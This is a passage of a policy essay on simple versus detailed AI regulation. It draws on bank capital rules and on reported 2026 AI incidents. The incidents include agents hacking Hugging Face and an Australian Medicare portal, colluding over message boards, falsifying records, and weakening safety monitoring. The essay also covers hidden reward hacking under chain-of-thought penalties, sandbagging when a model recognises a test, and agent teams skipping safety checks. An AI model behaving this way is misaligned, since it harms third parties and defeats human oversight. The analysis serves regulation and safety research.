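The floor is crude, but setting it still requires data. The researchers calculated it from the same 92 years that generated the simulated losses, which gave the bank some of the long-run information it had lacked. Frontier AI has no such record, so a regulator setting a floor under detailed AI requirements would have to choose its level by judgement.

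Bank regulators have used several floors, two of which Haldane and Madouros list. When Basel II came in, a temporary floor kept total requirements at 80% or more of the Basel I requirement. In the United States, the Collins amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set a floor at 100% of the simpler standardised requirement, so a bank's model can raise its requirement but never lower it. *Simplicity versus complexity in financial regulation*, the journal version of the simulation study, adds that some banks' models had cut mortgage risk weights to as little as 5%, and that Sweden and Norway introduced floors of 25% and 35%.

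Haldane and Madouros thought floors were not enough, because they leave the complex models in place. They preferred to remove internal models from the rules altogether and use standard charges for broad classes of asset. Regulators have moved partly in that direction. Trapanese's *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk* describes the final Basel III Accord as a step back towards simplicity.

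### How much data a detailed model needs

In investment, a detailed model can take a long time to outperform a simple rule. *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) compared an equal split between assets with 14 models for choosing an optimal portfolio, using seven sets of market data. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on risk-adjusted return, value to a risk-averse investor or the amount of trading required.

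They explain the problem with two assets that are in fact identical. Both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. Now suppose an investor slightly overestimates the first asset's return, at 9%. When two assets are equally volatile, the optimal weight on the first is

(m₁ − ρm₂) / [(1 − ρ)(m₁ + m₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the estimated returns and ρ is the correlation. With these numbers it comes to 0.0108/0.0017, or 635%. The model tells the investor to put more than six times their wealth into the first asset and to pay for it by betting 535% of their wealth against the second.

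The figure of 250 years of data for 25 assets comes from a formula that DeMiguel and colleagues derived and calibrated to US stock market data. The formula gives more than 500 years for 50 assets, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data. Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the research is messier than popular accounts suggest. For instance, the figure applies only to the most basic optimiser, although simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues suggest that more refined versions also need very long samples.

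DeMiguel and colleagues used the equal split as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. They found that optimising should do better when the sample is long, the assets are few and the best portfolio is much better than an equal one. They also found that models which ban bets against assets did much better than unconstrained models designed to allow for estimation error. Like a floor under a capital model, such a ban is a crude limit that rules out the model's most extreme outputs. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) replicated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that the equal split is still hard to beat.

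Haldane and Madouros ran a similar test on an invented asset. Its volatility followed a GARCH(3,3) process, in which volatility depends on the price shocks and the volatility of the previous three days. They generated 100,000 random price series and fitted models ranging from GARCH(1,1), which has three parameters, to GARCH(5,5), which has eleven. With less than about two years of daily data, the simple model predicted volatility better than the true model did, because the true model's seven parameters had to be estimated from so little data. The true model did better than a much simpler one only with more than 100,000 days of data, or 400 years.

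That number is so large partly because the simple model was nearly right, and the crossover formula gives an enormous sample size when the simple rule's bias is that small. The simple model was materially worse only when the sample reached about 1,000 years, so a regulator who chose it would have lost little. Once the sample was reasonably long, a regulator who chose the true model would also have lost little.

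Tests on real prices gave similar results. Haldane and Madouros forecast the risk of a portfolio of silver, wheat and hogs from 1970 to 2010, using monthly data that began in 1890. Simple averages of past volatility did clearly better than a GARCH model with samples of 20 to 30 years, and at least as well with 75 years. In a second test, on shares, the simple and complex models performed about equally for portfolios of two or three companies, but the simple model's lead grew with the number of companies.

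### Derivatives that offset each other

Two other Bank of England researchers, Noss and Murphy, made the case for detail in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, which describes a simple rule that failed on portfolios of interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments, usually fixed for floating, on an agreed sum called the notional value, which never changes hands. A dealer may hold thousands of swaps, some of which gain when rates rise and others when rates fall, so most of the risk cancels out.

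In 2012 the Basel Committee set a capital rule for swaps and other derivatives that pass through central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of each trade. The rule used the Current Exposure Method, which charges a fixed percentage of notional value. Regulators had designed this method for small portfolios that mostly bet in one direction, and it greatly overstated the risk of large, well-hedged ones. Portfolios that had never suffered a material loss now faced very large charges, which raised concern that banks would stop using central counterparties for such trades.

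Noss and Murphy argue that simple rules are not always this cautious. Another simple rule would add up all the positions and let gains and losses cancel completely, which assumes that interest rates at every maturity move together. If the three-year rate rises while the ten-year rate stays the same, a portfolio that looks perfectly hedged can lose a lot of money, and this rule would have required almost no capital against it.

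The Basel Committee (2014), in *The standardised approach for measuring counterparty credit risk exposures*, settled on something in between. It acknowledged that the old method's treatment of netting was too simplistic, and also that its percentages did not reflect how volatile markets had been in recent periods of stress. The new method sorts interest-rate positions in each currency into three buckets, for maturities of less than one year, one to five years and more than five years. Positions within a bucket cancel completely. If D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the net positions in the three buckets, the total exposure is

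√(D₁² + D₂² + D₃² + 1.4D₁D₂ + 1.4D₂D₃ + 0.6D₁D₃)

This amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring buckets and 0.3 between the shortest and the longest. The table applies three methods to pairs of positions of £100 million each, after adjustment for maturity. A plus sign means the position gains when rates rise, and a minus sign means it loses.

| Positions | Sizes added up | Everything netted | Three buckets |
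|---|---|---|---|
| +100 at three years, −100 at two years | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| +100 at three years, −100 at ten years | 200 | 0 | 77 |
| +100 at six months, −100 at ten years | 200 | 0 | 118 |
| +100 at three years, +100 at ten years | 200 | 200 | 184 |

Adding up sizes gives the same answer for all four portfolios, although the last is much riskier than the first. Netting everything treats the first three as riskless. The three buckets rank the four sensibly using only two maturity cut-offs and two correlations. Noss and Murphy praise this version for capturing the main features of the problem without too many parameters to calibrate.

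The new method can still understate exposure, because it lets two-year and three-year positions cancel completely even though those rates can move apart. ISDA, a derivatives trade association whose members would benefit from lower charges, argues in *SA-CCR shortcomings and untested impacts* that the method overstates exposures significantly because it gives too little credit for netting and collateral. Both criticisms could be right about different portfolios.

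The flat percentage failed on swaps for much the same reason that the fixed charges failed on CCC-C loans. Both rules treated exposures as alike when they differed greatly in something the rules did not measure, and more data would not have corrected that bias. A compute threshold would have the same weakness if models trained with the same number of FLOP differed greatly in how dangerous they are.

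Regulators could also respond without adding detail. One reader replied to Noss and Murphy that no single number captures the risk of a hedged derivatives portfolio, and that regulators should stop tying capital to an estimate of it. They could instead forbid banks to hold such portfolios in any legal form that puts the bank's own capital at risk. This would be a fixed limit, meaning a prohibition or cap that applies without anyone first estimating how risky a particular firm or system is. Regulators would avoid measuring risk, but they would still have to define what they prohibit, and that definition can itself be detailed. Haldane and Madouros noted that US regulators' consultation document on the Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading on their own account, ran to 298 pages.

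## What the AI incidents of 2026 offer as data for rule-makers

Researchers who compared bank capital rules had 42 failures of large banks to study. No frontier AI model has caused a catastrophe yet, so the nearest thing rule-makers have to a failure record is a series of incidents from 2026 in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. (An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself.) Rule-makers can use these incidents to check whether relevant observations really are scarce.

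### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. No human directed the attack, and the damage was limited to some private data and login credentials. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

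Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on July 19, connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, and disclosed this on July 21. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume.

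### The other incidents of 2026

On June 19, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that were not public. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after a review of "billions" of past runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency's inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The prime minister disclosed the breach at the United Nations, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported, and OpenAI apologised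 the following week.

OpenAI has also started to publish reports on its agents' misbehaviour. It released the first six under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By mid-October its list had 19 cases, most from May or June, with the earliest from January and the latest from October 6 (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

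Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Irregular, which runs tests for OpenAI, reported another incident with the company's models on July 29. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. OpenAI explained that one of them attacked a real website whose address happened to match that of a fictional target.

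The developer often learned of an incident long after it happened:

| Incident | Took place | OpenAI identified it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | by August 12 | September 23 |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | mid-October |

### Thirty releases without a catastrophe

How much does the absence of catastrophes tell a regulator? Suppose that every release of a frontier model has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n releases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p would make that chance less than 5%, a clean record is good evidence that p is lower. Setting the chance equal to 5% and solving gives a 95% upper bound:

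p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For a hypothetical 30 releases without a catastrophe, the bound is about 10% per release, or 9.5% without the approximation. If developers released ten models a year, a 9.5% risk per release would mean a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. A clean record of 30 releases is compatible with both that risk and no risk at all.

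The calculation shows only that the clean record itself adds little to what is known about the risk. Other knowledge, such as how the models performed in tests, may still point to a risk much lower than 10%.

More releases would lower the bound only slowly. Getting it to 1% takes about 300 releases without a catastrophe, and getting it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Regime shifts may make even 1% unreachable. If models change so fast that only the last two years of releases resemble the next one, ten releases a year leave 20 usable observations, and the bound never falls below 14%.

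To write a detailed rule, rule-makers need to know which features of an AI model make a catastrophe more likely, as well as the overall risk. In the tests on small American banks, a statistical model with five indicators did badly when the sample contained only about five failures. With no catastrophes to fit a model to, rule-makers have to base any weights for these features on judgement or lesser incidents.

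### Twelve hundred agents from one model

The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face break-in were too closely related to count as 1,200 independent observations of a lesser incident. About 95% were copies of a single internal research model, all working on the same test in the same week. They also influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that on July 11, after one agent had found a way in, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents' circumstances were also similar. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

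Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that resemble each other. If every pair among n observations has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth only as much as a smaller independent sample:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The right value of ρ for these agents is unknown, so the correlations in the table are illustrative. The second column's total of 30,000 agents is also illustrative.

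| Correlation | 1,200 agents are worth | 30,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the 1,200 agents carry about as much information as two independent ones. Adding another 28,800 makes almost no difference, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. A regulator would learn more by studying a few agents from each of ten different models.

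The 1,200 agents are a useful sample for finding out how this model behaves on this test. But for writing a rule that covers next year's models from several companies, they are close to a single observation, much as the 42 bank failures are arguably a single observation of banking crises.

Outsiders cannot calculate even the share of agents that joined the attack, because OpenAI withheld the exact number it had launched. The 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

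OpenAI's 19 published cases probably overlap in the same way. Forlini describes the model that downloaded the hospital data as internal and "highly persistent". OpenAI uses the same phrase for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the same model may have been involved in both incidents.

### Which incidents enter the record

The public learns about an incident only if somebody detects and discloses it. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. The first detects 80% of them and publishes all of those it detects, so 16 appear in the record. The second detects 20% and publishes half of those, so two appear. The first developer looks eight times as dangerous, although the only difference is that it monitors better and is more open. A detailed rule fitted to this record would treat good monitoring as a warning sign.

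OpenAI's list is by far the longest, perhaps because its agents misbehave more, because it has searched harder or because it publishes more of what it finds. It has certainly searched hard, combing through 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). The cluster of cases in May and June may be a real peak or may reflect which runs the search has covered. Later months will be hard to compare with earlier ones because, after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and testing, which should reduce the number of incidents, and extended its monitoring, which should increase the share it detects.

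Companies also have discretion over whether and when to disclose incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that used the wiki as a message board. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that California's disclosure rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI revealed its part voluntarily. OpenAI complained that the field has no standards for when and how to share such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

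This discretion probably skews the record towards incidents with outside victims. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, for the point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties, while incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden.

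Independent investigators can correct some of this, but they depend on the company too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could redact anything that was not public. Most of the about 1,300 records they had of agents' actions and reasoning were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents under investigation had falsified small parts of at least 7% of these records, though only in tests that were easy to spot. The investigators also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices. They stand by their conclusions, and their report is still the best evidence on the incident.

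### From small losses to large ones

A regulator might hope to estimate the frequency of catastrophes from the frequency of smaller incidents, which are at least observable. With fat-tailed losses, this works very badly. A common model of a fat tail is

share of incidents with losses above x = (x₀ / x)^α

where x₀ is the smallest loss that counts as an incident, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 incidents a year each cost at least $1 million, and that the regulator worries about losses above $10 billion, which are 10,000 times as large. If α is 1, one incident in 10,000 is that bad, and with 20 incidents a year that means one every 500 years.

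But the regulator has to estimate α from the same 20 incidents. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α/√n, or 0.22 here, so the 95% range runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. At the lower end, a $10 billion loss happens about once every nine years, and at the upper end about once every 28,000 years. The regulator therefore can't tell from one year of data whether such a loss is likely within a decade or practically impossible.

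Even this is generous, since it assumes that the 20 incidents are independent, that their losses are known, and that one curve describes losses from $1 million to $10 billion. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Many of the 2026 incidents involved agents cheating on tests or going too far in research tasks. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, the harm would come about in a completely different way, and a count of break-ins would be almost no help in estimating its likelihood.

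Near misses also prompt repairs, which could make later catastrophes rarer than the record implies. But more capable agents might do serious damage without many further warnings. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, takes roughly this view and calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, a regulator who waits for a longer series of near misses may never get one.

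A single incident can still be strong evidence that something is possible. Before July, a regulator could reasonably have doubted that agents would break into another company's systems without any human direction. One case was enough to remove that doubt, but it does not show how often such break-ins will happen or which models are most prone to them. Regulators would need to know both to write a detailed rule.

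### Tests that a regulator can order

Bank regulators had to wait for a crisis to find out which capital ratio predicted failure, because they could not make banks fail on purpose. An AI regulator can require a developer to run a model thousands of times before release and record the model's behavior. This is the best argument against treating frontier AI as a field without data, and I think it is largely right about models' abilities and tendencies.

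Tests have already produced a good deal of data. CNAS cites METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks came from cheating. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to.

Rare failures are much easier to measure in tests than in releases. If a model completes 3,000 independent runs without a dangerous action, the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions is 0.1%. Testers can also change one thing at a time, such as the instructions or a safeguard, and measure the effect, whereas bank regulators could not rerun the 2008 financial crisis with more capital in the banks.

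Data linking test results to severe harm are still missing. For any one use of a model:

chance of severe harm = (chance of a dangerous action) × (chance that severe harm follows from it)

Suppose thousands of runs put the first factor at 2%, with very little error, while informed guesses for the second factor range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of severe harm is then between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 50,000. More runs would make the first factor more precise but would not narrow this hundredfold range. A rule that weighs 20 evaluations against each other has the same problem, because the weights are supposed to reflect how much each result contributes to harm.

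Tests are more useful for clearing models than for deciding how strictly to treat the rest. If a model cannot carry out a dangerous action at all, the first factor is close to zero and the second hardly matters. This holds only if the test brings out everything the model can do, and CNAS notes that some models deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being evaluated.

Testing also creates risk. The Hugging Face break-in and the incident that Irregular reported both began in evaluations, and Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. A regulator who orders more tests of dangerous abilities would have to demand better containment as well.

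Money is another limit. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study a single week. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about $10 million a year, which would pay for 20 days of OpenAI's internal review. Its British counterpart has about $88 million, enough for roughly six months. For the foreseeable future, developers will have to produce or pay for most of the data.

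### Reporting and auditing

In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims. On this view, data is scarce partly because of policy, and lawmakers can reduce the scarcity.

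A reporting system's design determines which gaps in the data it fills. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices, including which incidents count, whether they must have caused harm, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Counting events that could have caused harm produces many more observations. Compulsory reporting and anonymity both make the data depend less on a company's willingness to talk.

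Compulsory reporting alone would not make the two imaginary developers' figures comparable. The first would still report 16 incidents, and the second would now report the four it had detected. A regulator who also knew their detection rates could divide 16 by 0.8 and 4 by 0.2, and get the true figure of 20 for both. CNAS wants developers to report on their monitoring systems as well as their incidents, including incidents involving unreleased models. This is one of its less conspicuous proposals, but it may therefore be among its most valuable.

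The definition of an incident matters just as much. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked California to cover models still in training, but only for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins but leave out incidents confined to a developer's own systems, the ones Greenblatt expects to stay hidden.

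A duty to report has few parameters, so lawmakers can adopt it before they have the data that a detailed rule needs. Within a few years it could produce a usable record of common, minor incidents. It cannot produce one for catastrophes, because there have been none and everyone hopes there never will be.

Auditors could supply what incident reports leave out, such as how many agents a company ran and under what safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public disclosure is not enough, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, of which the top two are not yet feasible. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. METR also wants independent investigators to trace the causes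 of serious incidents, which could take weeks or months per incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Audit data also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to expire when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring between full audits.

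## A misplaced training penalty at Google and the limits of causal knowledge

A regulator could collect thousands of incident reports and still not know why AI models misbehave. Without that knowledge, a detailed rule has its own bias, which more data will not remove. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which an apparently sensible way to discourage cheating made the cheating harder to see.

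Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) called this a boon for safety researchers, who can read how a model reached its answer, but warned that the written reasoning is not always a faithful account. Researchers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model asked to fix a program might write code that passes the known tests and does nothing else.

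### The training run

During one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

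If the 26% is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, the figures work out like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

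The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts, but not that it caused the extra shortcuts, which training can produce without it.

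### How a penalty teaches silence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. A shortcut gets past the checks 90% of the time, but costs 0.7 points if the grader notices it. The grader notices 95% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

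| Attempt | Average score without a penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The penalty makes shortcuts that the model mentions score worse than honest attempts. Shortcuts it doesn't mention still score best, so training makes them more common. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive for this to happen, because training favours these attempts even when the omission is accidental.

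The penalty would work as intended only if the grader detected more than about 71% of silent shortcuts. If the grader could see only the solutions, it would detect 20% of shortcuts whatever the reasoning contained. Taking shortcuts would still raise the model's expected reward, but hiding them would not, so people reading the reasoning could still find them.

### Length and dependence on a causal theory

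If a legislature had wanted to stop AI models from cheating before Google published these figures, it might have adopted a long code specifying how graders should score reasoning, with separate penalties for each kind of shortcut. Or it might have adopted a single sentence: "Developers must penalise any sign of cheating in a model's reasoning." The short rule would have done just as much damage as the long code, because both would have rested on the same false assumption that a model which stops mentioning shortcuts has stopped taking them.

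This suggests that a rule's length matters less than how heavily it depends on a causal theory. That inference comes from a single experiment in training, not regulation, but it fits the banking evidence. The leverage ratio did well at large banks partly because its link to insolvency is arithmetic and needs no theory of why banks fail.

Length still matters somewhat, because a longer rule usually depends on more causal assumptions. If a rule works only when ten independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the rule has a 35% chance of working, compared with 90% for a rule with one such assumption. But a short rule that depends on a wild guess can be worse than a long rule based on well-tested claims. And in many long rules, the other requirements still work when one is mistaken.

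Even the direction of the right policy can depend on an assumption. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of a principal who trains an agent in some situations and hopes that the lesson carries over to others. Under the paper's main assumptions, the principal should over-correct, training the agent to go further than the principal would want in those situations. Under a more pessimistic objective, it may be best to under-correct or not to train at all. Making the agent's preferences easier to change helps when the principal knows what preferences training could produce and full alignment is among them. Otherwise it can do harm. A law requiring "strong corrective training" would implicitly assume that the conditions favoring such training hold.

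A regulator who banned penalties on reasoning after reading Google's report would also be relying on a theory, namely that reasoning stays informative if developers leave it alone. Google's figures only partly support this, since 11.2% of shortcuts were already silent at the start of training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

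### Learning to please the grader

Researchers do understand some of what reinforcement learning does to models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning leads models to aim for whatever they expect the grader to reward. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

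The researchers therefore set the two against each other. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to break a promise to a supervisor in order to finish. The table shows how often they broke it, for an early and a late stage of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training:

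| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The 87% was close to the rate before the model saw any invented documents, which is consistent with the model already acting as if graders wanted finished tasks. In a similar test of harmless coding style choices across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model also increasingly sided with the grader, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

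The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter. Still, its null result is a reason not to write a rule that assumes reinforcement learning always has this effect.

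Other researchers are working on a more general theory of which traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz]

Here z is how strongly an answer shows the trait, w is the weight that training gives the answer (scaled to average 1), and Δz is any change in how strongly the same answer shows it. The first term, a covariance, means that a trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers with higher weights, even if it didn't contribute to their reward. Suppose half of a model's answers show the trait, and training gives them a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the first term raises the trait's share from 50% to 60%.

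In an experiment with math problems, the researchers held the second term at zero and tracked features inside the model for 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but the size and path of the change could differ between features.

The Price equation is an identity, like the arithmetic of insolvency. But a bank supervisor can read the leverage ratio off a balance sheet, whereas the correlation between a trait and reward has to be measured again whenever the training tasks change. A regulator therefore cannot calculate in advance which traits next year's training will favour.

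Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a related framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If that is right, requiring developers to train on a wider range of tasks could make reward-seeking more common, even though it sounds like an obvious safety measure. The researchers say that the debate about why traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, which they hope measurements will make it possible to test.

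### Why teams of agents check less

Developers increasingly let several agents work on a task together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why such teams can act less safely than one agent using the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. A lone agent built the whole program, while a team split the work between a manager and eight coders.

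With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. The researchers traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. The lone agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

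The explanation fits less well for agents that built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. In that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest, and the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The study also used only Anthropic's models, and another AI model labelled the agents' behaviour.

The research did produce practical results. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably make them work more safely, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable fix was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The written requirements helped somewhat without making agents test more, probably by making them more cautious. So a requirement can work for a different reason than its designers intended.

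Other work suggests that the right fix depends on the setting. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one instructs the other. Harmful actions reached 65% on tasks that the same model mostly refused when asked directly. Neither stricter instructions for the subordinate nor reminders of accountability for the agent in charge were enough alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and shared a resource. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget, while blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with group food orders.

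In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation for them.

### Models that respond to the test

Bank managers do game the measures that regulators watch, as Goodhart's law would predict, but a mortgage is equally likely to default whether or not a supervisor is examining it. An AI model, by contrast, may itself behave differently when its input looks like a test, without anyone at the developer intending this.

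Højmark and colleagues describe models that chose what users wanted over what the grader wanted because they had identified the choice as a test and expected graders to reward it. They also describe a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this problem, because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its instructions as a test. A model's written reasoning does not always reveal such behaviour. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

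This weakens the evidence that a regulator gets from ordering more tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens in a share r of runs, and takes a dangerous action at rate b otherwise. Then:

measured rate = (1 − r) × b

If a model recognised 95% of 3,000 clean runs as tests, only 150 of them were informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. Running more tests would help only if the regulator knew what share of them the model recognised, which is hard to measure.

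Further training, the usual response to a failed test, has a related weakness. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may change what a model expects graders to reward in that setting without changing its underlying preferences. A law that required developers to retrain a model until it passed could therefore improve the model's score while changing little else about it.

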